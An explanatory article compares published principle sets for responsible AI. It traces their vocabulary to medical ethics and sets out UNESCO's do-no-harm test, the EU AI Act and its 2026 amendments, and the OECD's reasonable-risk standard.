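# How principle sets for responsible AI development agree and differ

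## What AI principle sets are and where they came from

An AI principle set is a published list of values or duties for people who build and use artificial intelligence. Each entry usually has a short heading, such as fairness, transparency, privacy or safety, and a sentence or paragraph explaining what it calls for. Governments, international bodies, engineering associations, universities, non-profits and companies have issued these lists, most of them since 2016. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 70 from the three years up to May 2019, and many more have followed. The lists share much of their vocabulary, but it is harder to tell whether they call for the same things.

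A principle in this sense is more general than a rule. In 1979, a US commission on medical research defined basic ethical principles as general judgments that justify the many particular prescriptions about how to act, and that definition still fits. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adds values as a more general layer above principles. In its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), values are "motivating ideals", and principles spell them out more concretely so that people can operationalise them, or turn them into steps, tests, records or limits that someone can carry out and check.

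Issuers write for different audiences. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel wrote mainly about their own work or their own industry. UNESCO addresses its member states first and developers second. The engineering association IEEE wrote for "technologists", a word it uses broadly for anyone who researches, designs, manufactures or markets AI systems. Morley and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, also note a more self-interested motive among many of these organisations, which want to shape the conversation about ethical AI around their own priorities.

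### Principles, standards, soft law and law

The word "principle" describes the content of a text, but the consequences of ignoring a principle depend on the kind of document it appears in.

Most AI principle sets from international bodies are soft law, meaning rules that states or organisations endorse but that no court enforces directly. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a survey for the Council of Europe, describes soft law as persuasive, with a practical influence on decisions comparable to that of binding rules. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, can issue a Decision of its Council, which binds every member that did not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not binding but expresses a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to do their best to meet. Its members chose a Recommendation for AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial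 Intelligence* (2019). UNESCO also asks states to apply its text "on a voluntary basis", but this includes passing legislation where a state needs it.

A technical standard is narrower and more detailed. It sets out a process or specification that an engineer can follow and somebody else can check. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) was a discussion draft, and its drafters expected parts of it to feed into formal standards. IEEE had by then approved three projects to write them: P7000, on how to handle ethical concerns during system design, P7001, on transparency, and P7002, on data privacy. (The OECD also calls its Recommendation a "standard", but there the word means a common reference point for governments.)

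A company policy binds the staff of one organisation. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) proposes separate layers for the UN's own use of AI: ethical principles; then architectural standards, assessment methods and tools; and finally a policy to govern whether staff follow all of these, with training alongside. A company that publishes only principles has just the first layer.

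Laws are rules that courts and regulators enforce. Principles sometimes become law, and there is a well-documented case in medicine, the field that much of the vocabulary of AI principles comes from.

### The medical vocabulary

In 1972 a newspaper revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. The study had continued long after doctors knew that penicillin worked. Two years later Congress created a commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) named three: respect for persons, beneficence (the duty to do good) and justice. White (2020) reports in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* that the US health department and the Food and Drug Administration substantially revised their regulations in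 response in 1981, adopting most of the commission's recommendations on institutional review boards, the committees that must approve a study before it can enrol anyone.

The Belmont commission had no separate principle against causing harm. It put "do not harm" inside beneficence, next to a rule to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. In the same year the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which pulled the two apart and produced the list that most of medicine now uses:

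- Autonomy: respect a patient's right to make informed decisions, including the decision to refuse treatment.
- Non-maleficence: do not cause harm.
- Beneficence: act for the patient's good.
- Justice: distribute care and resources fairly.

The list is still in everyday use, lately also as the basis for *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of how language models handle clinical dilemmas.

According to White, Beauchamp and Childress had two reasons for separating non-maleficence from beneficence. People already distinguish harming from failing to help when they talk about morality, and they defensibly hold that duties not to injure are "more stringent than our duties to benefit others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes rules of non-maleficence as prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially and that can justify legal bans.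 Rules of beneficence require positive action, allow some partiality and rarely justify punishing people who fail to follow them. Most moral philosophers count both as obligations, though Bernard Gert, for one, accepted a general duty not to cause harm but no general duty to help others.

The Belmont commission observed that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that this learning may expose people to risk. It saw this as a difficulty for the physiologist Claude Bernard's stricter view that a researcher should not injure one person, whatever the benefit to others. AI developers face much the same difficulty, because they cannot learn how a system affects people without at some point letting people use it.

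In Beauchamp and Childress's principles of medical ethics, which *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* reproduces, the duty to prevent and remove harm belongs to beneficence, and non-maleficence covers only the harm one inflicts. AI documents often combine the two. The European Commission's expert group has a principle called "prevention of harm", and Morley and colleagues place it in the row for non-maleficence. The difference matters in practice because a developer who harms nobody directly, but does nothing about foreseeable misuse by others, may satisfy the medical duty of non-maleficence and still fail a duty of prevention.

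The medical list is also unranked. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics*, a teaching framework that follows Beauchamp and Childress on this point, treats the principles as *prima facie*, each with equal weight when deliberation begins. If two conflict, someone has to balance them in the particular case or specify them into a more detailed policy. *Compassionate Principlism* repeats an example from Beauchamp and Childress in which a physician must choose between staying late with a patient and taking her son to the library as promised. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether it could wait and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, she stays. Giving the principles equal weight at the start is in some tension with the claim that duties not to injure are more stringent, and the tension carries over when people use the same vocabulary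 for AI.

These terms entered AI partly because researchers used them to compare principle sets that had already been written. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) examined six prominent documents and found that the four medical principles, plus a fifth they called explicability, covered all 47 principles in them. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and can tell who is responsible for it. This finding does not prove that the 47 principles came from medical ethics. The IEEE draft, for example, one version of which was among the six, opens with Aristotle's idea of *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. Floridi and Cowls also warn that similar terms often mean different things, and they could not tell from the six documents whether the duty to do no harm falls on developers or on the technology.

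Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, worries that AI developers adopted the language of medicine's principles without the conditions that made it useful there. Doctors have a patient whose interests come first, long-standing professional norms, tested methods for applying principles, and legal accountability when they fail. AI developers had no close equivalent when he wrote. He grants that medicine's standards did not prevent every abuse, but they gave people a basis for judging abuses.

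### Human rights and engineering safety

Human rights law also supplied terms such as dignity, equality, privacy and freedom of expression. UNESCO and the OECD both invoke the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and the IEEE committee on general principles put human rights first among its aims. Rights differ from principles that all start out equal, because whoever wants to limit a right must justify the limit. UNESCO's wording requires the limit to have a lawful basis and to be "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". Ienca and Vayena found that only slightly more than half of the documents in their survey explicitly called for promoting human rights or warned against violating them.

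Engineering contributed robustness, security, reliability and safety, along with attention to the conditions in which a system is used. Under the OECD's safety principle, for example, systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse and in other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable" risks. Designers of cars or medical devices would find this approach familiar. It allows for some remaining risk if the maker has dealt with enough of it, whereas "do no harm", read literally, does not.

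### The main documents in order

- December 2016: IEEE publishes the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment.
- January 2017: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, develops the Asilomar AI Principles with participants at a conference of that name.
- April 2019: the European Commission's expert group publishes its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
- May 2019: the OECD adopts its Recommendation on the 22nd, and three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with Chinese government backing, releases the Beijing AI Principles.
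- November 2021: UNESCO's General Conference adopts its Recommendation.
- May 2024: the OECD revises its text to take account of generative AI, misinformation and the safe shutdown of misbehaving systems.

Morley and colleagues saw the close similarity between the OECD and Beijing texts as evidence that agreement on the basics now reached beyond the West. They still called the consensus "fragile" because the terminology varies slightly between sets and nobody can be sure that the meaning is always the same.

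### Four levels of agreement

Agreement between principle sets is usually called convergence, but the word can refer to several different things. This matters because, as Mittelstadt explains, terms like fairness and dignity are "essentially contested". People with different political and philosophical beliefs interpret them differently, in good faith, and the differences surface only when someone tries to apply them. Consensus on a principle does not justify the specific requirements people derive from it. Each step needs its own argument, and there is no universally accepted hierarchy for deciding between competing norms.

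It helps, then, to separate four levels at which two principle sets can agree.

1. The same word: both documents use the term.
2. The same meaning: both issuers understand the same thing by it.
3. The same required action: a developer who follows either document has to do the same things. Transparency often fails here. Ienca and Vayena found that most guidelines want it, but that it remains unclear whether developers should publish source code, the underlying data or something else.
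4. The same priority: when the principle conflicts with another, the same one prevails under both documents.

Two documents can agree at a later one of these levels even if they differ at an earlier one. For example, Beauchamp and Childress had a principle of non-maleficence and the Belmont commission did not, but both told researchers not to harm people.

The OECD Recommendation and the 2016 IEEE draft both use the word "safety" in a heading. The OECD principle is titled "Robustness, security and safety", and the IEEE chapter is titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". AGI and ASI refer to future AI of very great and very general ability.

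The meanings overlap only partly. The OECD wants any AI system, including quite ordinary ones, to work properly without unreasonable risk. The IEEE chapter is about future systems whose unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as they grow more capable. A faulty program for screening loan applications could fall under the OECD's meaning but would hardly come up in the IEEE chapter.

The OECD wants mechanisms, "as appropriate", that allow people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It also asks for risk management at every phase of a system's life. The IEEE committee warns that safety may be difficult to retrofit, which suggests starting safety work before a highly capable system exists. One developer could do both, and some of the work would be the same, but a reliable off switch does much more to meet the OECD's request than to address the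 IEEE committee's concern.

The OECD and IEEE differ on priority. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them "as a whole", without ranking them. IEEE puts human wellbeing first and proposes it as the metric for progress. So both use the word "safety" and partly agree on what it means and what action it requires, but they do not agree on priority.

### Four positions

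The main documents also differ in how they treat harm, benefit and proof, and most of their approaches fall into four positions. Under the do-no-harm position, associated with UNESCO and the European Union, people must prevent possible harms and justify using AI at all before counting any benefit in its favour. Under the OECD's reasonable-risk position, some risk is acceptable because it accompanies benefit, but unreasonable risk is not. IEEE's position, well-being by design, is that engineers should aim for human flourishing from the start. The fourth position, preventive safety, is that developers must test for severe harms, guard against them and, if necessary, stop before they occur, without waiting for proof that they will.

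Real documents mix these. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists "Safety and security" as a principle immediately after "Proportionality and do no harm", and its preamble says that dealing with risks should not hamper innovation. The OECD's first principle is about well-being. The IEEE draft emphasizes flourishing, but its chapter on the dangers of highly capable AI is closer to preventive safety than to Aristotle's ethics.

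## The do-no-harm position of UNESCO and the European Union

The case for putting harm first begins with the people who bear it, who may have had no say in using the technology. When a bank buys software to screen loan applications, the bank and the vendor agree to the sale, but the applicants have no part in the decision. If the program wrongly rejects some of them, they gain nothing from the hours it saves the bank. A simple sum of benefits and harms hides this, because the total can be positive even when the same group loses every time. UNESCO makes a related point in the preamble to its Recommendation, which calls for respecting "the desire of some people not to take part in all technological developments". The preamble also notes that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics, so many people who will live with the effects of AI have had little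 say in its rules.

Some harms are also permanent, which makes compensation a poor remedy. Nobody can reverse a death, and a fake intimate image that has spread online is almost impossible to withdraw. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the EU's AI Act, introduces a ban on software that makes such images, partly because the harm may be serious and lasting and because the software enables abuse on a large scale.

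Another weakness of waiting for complaints is that people will not complain about unfair treatment they do not know about. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit.

These arguments strongly support requiring whoever wants to use a system to justify it beforehand. They are weaker support for refusing every system that might hurt somebody, because refusal can also harm people who did not choose it. UNESCO's Recommendation contains support for both conclusions.

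### UNESCO's test for using AI

The core of the position is in paragraphs 25 to 27 of the Recommendation. The first two come under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm" and the third under "Safety and security".

UNESCO begins by saying that AI technologies do not necessarily help people or the environment to flourish. In other words, nobody gets to assume a benefit just because a system is new or clever. The conditions that follow are not numbered in the original, but they are easier to see as a list:

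1. The aim must be legitimate.
2. No process at any stage of the system's life, from research to disposal, may exceed what the aim requires.
3. The method must be appropriate and proportional to the aim. This applies to the decision to use AI at all, as well as to the choice between AI methods.
4. The method must not infringe UNESCO's foundational values, and in particular its use must not violate or abuse human rights.
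5. The method must suit the context and have "rigorous scientific foundations".
6. If a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, a human being must make the final determination.
7. Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result.

A system has to meet all of these conditions, so doing well on one does not make up for failing another. Suppose a school wants to take attendance using cameras with facial recognition. The aim is legitimate, but a teacher with a register can do the job in two minutes, so the cameras probably exceed what the aim requires. If so, the proposal fails before anyone weighs the time saved against the pupils' loss of privacy. If the school proposed software meant to read pupils' attention from their faces, it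 would also have to show that the underlying science is sound.

Benefits still matter in this test, because a legitimate aim is usually a benefit to somebody, and judging whether a method is proportional requires asking how much it contributes to that aim. But the person who proposes the system has to show that AI is an appropriate way to get the benefit, and no benefit makes up for a violation of human rights. UNESCO also intends its framework to give societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies".

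The sixth condition is related to paragraph 36, on human oversight. UNESCO accepts there that people may sometimes choose to rely on AI because it works well, but holds that the decision to hand over control remains theirs and that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. "As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, but UNESCO does not list any.

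### What "preclude" requires

Paragraph 25 also contains the strictest wording in the position. If any harm to people, human rights, communities, society or the environment is possible, there should be procedures for risk assessment and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm".

This trigger is broad in almost every respect. The harm only has to be possible, and UNESCO sets no minimum probability or size. (Precaution, which the preventive-safety position takes further, deals with how to act when the probability is unknown.) UNESCO does not define harm, but the range is wide under paragraph 14, where no human being or community should be harmed "physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally". Read literally, that covers a translator who loses work to translation software.

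The response to the trigger is also strict, because to preclude a harm is to rule it out rather than only reduce it. Paragraph 27 applies the same idea to safety risks ("unwanted harms") and vulnerabilities to attack, both of which it says should be avoided, prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life.

Paragraph 25 can also be read more mildly, because it requires procedures and measures meant to preclude harm, not a guarantee that no harm occurs. A ministry that studied the risks and acted on its findings could argue that it had complied even if someone was still hurt. That argument would be harder to make under paragraph 14, which states without any such qualification that nobody should be harmed.

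Other parts of the Recommendation are less strict. On discrimination, UNESCO asks for "all reasonable efforts" to minimize and avoid biased outcomes, and on trust it refers to "adequate measures" to mitigate risks. In paragraph 11, UNESCO acknowledges that the values and principles may conflict, and calls for assessing each situation in a way that takes proportionality into account and complies with human rights. The Recommendation seems hard to apply without this paragraph, because the strict passages contain no method for choosing between two harms.

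### UNESCO's assessment tools

UNESCO puts its do-no-harm position into practice mainly through impact assessments, which are structured studies of whom a system may affect and how, made before and during its use. The Recommendation asks member states to introduce frameworks for these assessments that cover human rights, labour rights, the environment and other social effects, with particular attention to marginalized and vulnerable people. It also asks states and companies to develop due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harms linked to their work.

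UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a 51-page instrument for studying a particular AI system. It opens with scoping questions, and its stated goal is to identify benefits, concerns and risks, along with measures to prevent, mitigate, monitor and redress them. Benefits come first in that list, even though the tool carries out a do-no-harm principle. This fits the role of proportionality, because an assessor who recorded only risks would have nothing to judge them against. Including redress implies that some harms will get past the preventive measures.

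The second tool examines countries. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) helps a government find out how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation. As UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* entry on the European platform AI4Europe explains, the questions fall under five dimensions:

- legal and regulatory
- social and cultural
- economic
- scientific and educational
- technological and infrastructural

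Each dimension breaks down into categories and then into specific indicators, some of them numerical.

The findings so far are mostly about institutions. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) credits the country with taking part in regional discussions on AI governance and with work on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines. It also found that Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy and somewhat fragmented institutional arrangements. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws made it a regional leader on the readiness indicators. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports that India's assessment covered governance, the workforce and infrastructure, and included consultations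 with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society.

Chile is the clearest case of an assessment influencing policy. The assessment's findings informed the national AI policy and a bill that reached Congress in May 2024. The bill would sort AI systems by level of risk and combine regulation with self-regulation.

A readiness report can show whether a country has the laws and offices that a harmed person would need, but it isn't designed to show whether any particular system has harmed anyone. Another limitation is that governments help produce the reports. El Salvador's national AI agency worked with UNESCO on its report, and India's electronics ministry launched the Indian one jointly with UNESCO. This probably makes officials more willing to act on the findings, but it also lets them help describe their own performance.

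### The European expert group

The European Union arrived at a similar principle two years before UNESCO. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Prevention of harm means that AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse. The group included harm to dignity and to mental and physical integrity, and asked for particular care where one side has much more power or information than the other, as between employers and workers. This concern is close to the argument about people who did not choose the risk.

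The group did not treat the principle as absolute. It gave predictive policing as an example of a conflict, because the software might help prevent crime but needs surveillance that restricts people's liberty. The group also expected the overall benefits of AI systems to substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, so the European version of do no harm included a benefit test from the start.

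To make the principles more practical, the High-Level Expert Group on AI derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
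4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and what it can and can't do, and they can get an explanation of its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible and involves the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and takes account of other living beings.
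7. Accountability: somebody is responsible for the outcome, auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

The second requirement relates most directly to harm. The group described it as the only way to ensure that unintentional harm "can be minimized and prevented". It is unclear from this phrase whether developers must prevent such harm or only minimize it.

The guidelines came with a list of questions for checking each requirement. Organisations could try it out from June to December 2019 and report problems through a survey, interviews or an online forum. The group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. Teams assess themselves by answering questions such as whether they considered a mechanism for including the widest possible range of stakeholders in the design. A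 team that briefly considered the idea and rejected it could truthfully answer yes. The list is useful to developers who want to find problems, but it gives outsiders little assurance about developers who aren't looking for them.

### The AI Act as prevention of harm

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that, by its own account, drew largely on the expert group's work. A public consultation on the paper received more than 1,200 contributions. The AI Act that followed in 2024 divides AI systems into four levels of risk, and the principle of preventing harm takes a different form at each of the top two.

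At the top are uses that the EU regards as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. The European Commission counts nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
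- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

UNESCO also excludes social scoring. The EU does not ban "mass surveillance" by name, but its bans on face scraping and live identification prohibit some of the same practices. Most of the EU's bans make no exception for uses that are meant to be beneficial. For example, an employer who uses emotion recognition on staff breaks the law even if the employer sincerely believes it will make them happier.

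The ninth ban shows how much detail a simple prohibition needs. The European Parliament and Council added it in 2026, mainly in response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It applies to a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) that intends the system to produce such material. It also applies to a provider without that intention if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

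Here the EU imposes a duty of prevention that medical non-maleficence would not clearly include, since users, rather than developers, usually make the images. But it does not require that general-purpose image generators never produce such an image. The Parliament and Council also exempted legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban on abuse material, and they left providers free to develop the underlying ability to make images. They defended the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business because it is "closely tailored".

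The next level, high risk, covers many more systems. It includes AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery, and AI used in sensitive areas. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system in one of these areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk. The provider makes that judgment itself but must document it before the system goes on the market, and the authorities can ask to see the document.

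The central duty for high-risk systems is in Article 9, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. A provider has to run a risk management system throughout the life of the product, as follows:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate those risks, including the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
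3. Add any risks that come to light in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks: first eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, then give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.
5. Test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

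The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to affect children or other vulnerable groups. After these steps, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

That is much weaker than "preclude". Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and it leaves out the environment, which UNESCO includes. So the EU applies "do no harm" strictly only to the banned practices. For high-risk systems, it requires a documented effort to prevent harm and tolerates the remaining risk. This is close to the OECD's standard of unreasonable risk.

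### The timetable in late 2026

Most of the bans apply now, but the main high-risk duties do not. The EU moved their starting dates in the summer of 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, with the main high-risk duties now excepted |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material begins to apply |
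| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

*Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, counts the December 2026 addition as two new prohibitions and the Commission counts it as one, but the difference is only in the numbering.

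The European Parliament and Council's amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses would have begun. The official reason for the delay was that the supporting technical standards and the national authorities were late. Without them, companies would have paid more to comply with rules whose practical meaning was still unsettled.

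The delay is a drawback under the do-no-harm position because the people these duties protect have to wait another sixteen months. Older laws give them some protection in the meantime, but the European Commission describes those laws as insufficient for the specific problems of AI. Even after the delay ends, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for some time. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only assists users or improves performance. They maintain that the changes as a whole do not reduce the level of protection.

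Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and delayed the duties without fixing them. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, attributes the 2026 changes to the political debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. That seems fair, since the changes delayed the Act's broadest duties but also added a ban.

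### The UN system and India

Two later documents show how far the phrase "do no harm" can travel.

In 2022 the UN's Chief Executives Board, made up of the heads of UN organisations, endorsed ten principles for the UN system's own use of AI. The list draws on UNESCO's Recommendation but splits UNESCO's first principle in two, with "do no harm" first and defined purpose, necessity and proportionality second. UN organisations should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm to individuals or groups, and should monitor both the intended and unintended effects of their systems. The argument about choice is especially strong in this setting, because a refugee who must register with an agency to receive food cannot realistically refuse the agency's software or go to another provider.

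India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics ministry published in November 2025, use the same phrase differently. At their launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said the principle of "do no harm" defines the spirit of the framework. Yet one of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", under which responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint, all other things being equal. The guidelines rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and they do not recommend a separate AI law for now.

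These two ideas are compatible if "all other things being equal" is a real condition. A serious risk of harm would mean that other things were not equal, so the preference for innovation would not apply. But UNESCO's test requires the person who proposes to use AI to justify it, while India's guidelines seem to expect a reason from the person who wants to hold it back. The two approaches would give the same answer for a system with an obvious and serious danger. They could easily give different answers for one with a modest benefit and a risk that nobody has studied.

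When India and UNESCO launched their readiness report in 2026, Digital Watch reported Sood's view that the speed of adoption matters less than "how thoughtfully we shape" the technology.

### Does almost every useful system harm someone?

The main objection to the position is that it would rule out nearly every AI system. A program that helps an emergency department decide which patients to see first will sometimes place a seriously ill person too far down the queue. Even if it makes this mistake less often than nurses do, a hospital that has to preclude every possible harm can't use it, and patients whose illness the program would have caught will suffer. Similarly, a hiring tool that is fairer than the managers it assists will still reject some good applicants, and a good translation program will still take work from translators.

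Defenders can reply that proportionality limits the duty to do no harm. UNESCO put the two ideas under one heading, and in its paragraph on conflicts between principles it assumes that people will have to weigh them. On this reading, the hospital may use the program if it has a legitimate aim, good evidence that the program works, no less intrusive way of getting the same result, and a nurse or doctor who makes the final decision. It has to keep looking for errors and correct those it finds, but it doesn't have to promise that there will be none. The EU follows the same logic when it accepts residual risk in Article 9.

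The reply convincingly describes how UNESCO and the EU expect people to apply the duty, but it makes the position less distinctive, since a hospital that followed the OECD's approach would probably do many of the same things. Two differences remain. A system can fail UNESCO's test even though its benefits exceed its harms, for instance because one more nurse at the desk would achieve the same result with less risk. The position also rules out some uses whatever their benefits.

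Proportionality also leaves a good deal to judgment. UNESCO recommends consulting the people affected, ethical deliberation, due diligence and impact assessment, but two careful teams could do all of this and reach opposite conclusions. UNESCO does not specify what to compare the harm with. If the hospital compares the program with the nurses' record, the program reduces harm overall. But it may make different mistakes from the nurses, so some patients whom a nurse would have seen at once would have to wait, and the reduction in total harm does little to justify the delay to them.

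## The reasonable-risk position of the OECD

Turning down an AI system can also leave people worse off. Suppose a mining company could use software to run a drill and move its miners away from the rock face. The software will sometimes make mistakes, and one may injure somebody. But if the company rejects it for that reason, the miners keep working where falling rock injures people. A rule based only on the harm the software might do leaves out those injuries.

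The OECD wants developers and governments to consider both. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) says AI can relieve harm by, for example, taking over dangerous tasks, predicting when infrastructure needs maintenance, and helping investigators find cases of human trafficking or child labour.

Safeguards also take money and time, which developers have in limited supply. According to *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD's page explaining its safety principle, protection has costs and some risks call for a higher standard of prevention than others. A company that had to rule out every possible harm would need to work as hard on a music recommender as on a surgical robot, but one that only has to rule out unreasonable risks can put most of its effort into the robot.

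The political argument for flexible wording is that it makes wide agreement easier. Forty-seven jurisdictions have endorsed the Recommendation: the OECD's 38 members, eight other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine) and the European Union. According to *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 revision, non-binding wording lets each government adapt the principles to its own circumstances at a manageable pace. The EU, which bans some uses of AI, could therefore endorse the same text as countries with no AI law. But wide agreement doesn't require flexible wording, since UNESCO's much larger membership adopted a stricter text two years after the original Recommendation.

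Governments have used the discretion that the OECD's principles leave them. In a report to its Council on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had built on the principles in their strategies and governance frameworks.

### The five principles as revised in May 2024

The Recommendation has five principles for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life, including the organisations that deploy or operate it. In the current version they are:

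1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** People should actively pursue good outcomes for humanity and the planet, such as extending what people can do, reducing inequality and protecting nature.
2. **Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** AI actors should respect all of these, along with fairness and privacy, throughout a system's life. They should also address misinformation that AI amplifies and provide safeguards such as human oversight.
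3. **Transparency and explainability.** AI actors should help people understand what a system can and can't do, tell them when they are dealing with one, and give those it harms enough information to challenge its output.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risks, and people should be able to correct or stop them.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for the other four principles. They should keep records that make a system's outputs traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

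In the second half of the Recommendation, the OECD advises governments to invest in AI research, build the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape policy to encourage innovation, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. So the OECD is trying to increase the use of AI as well as make it safer. In the preamble, the OECD calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate" and describes trustworthiness as something companies could compete on.

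The OECD chose the word "accountability" deliberately. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* uses "liability" for adverse legal consequences and "accountability" for the expectation that an organisation can explain its decisions and will act to get a better result after a bad one. An organisation could meet that expectation by documenting its key decisions or allowing an audit. National law determines whether it also has to pay damages.

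### The qualifiers that set the standard

The OECD does not define the "unreasonable" risks that its safety principle rules out. In ordinary use, a risk is unreasonable if it is too large for its benefits, or if someone could have reduced it with little effort or expense. The mine's drill may still be capable of hurting someone, but it has to cope with dust and with a tired operator who presses the wrong button, because both are foreseeable.

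"Undue harm", which triggers the clause on overriding or decommissioning a system, works in a similar way. A fraud detector that holds up a legitimate card payment for ten minutes does some harm, but few people would call that harm undue. The clause also covers "undesired behaviour", which is broader in one respect, because a system can behave in ways nobody wanted before it has harmed anyone.

Other qualifiers limit what each organisation has to do:

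- **Role.** A company that trains a model, a cloud provider that hosts it and a hospital that uses it on patients each answer for their own part.
- **Context.** The hospital would owe a patient a fuller explanation of a diagnosis than a shop owes a customer for a product recommendation.
- **State of the art.** Organisations should do what current methods allow. This raises the standard as methods improve, but it can also excuse a failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

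The OECD's safety principle requires systems to be free of unreasonable risks, without mentioning the state of the art, but its accountability principle holds AI actors accountable for that requirement only in a way "consistent with the state of the art". If no known method makes a system reasonably safe, the system fails the safety principle, but its developer could still argue that it had done everything the accountability principle required. The sensible reading is that the developer shouldn't release the system, though the OECD doesn't say this explicitly.

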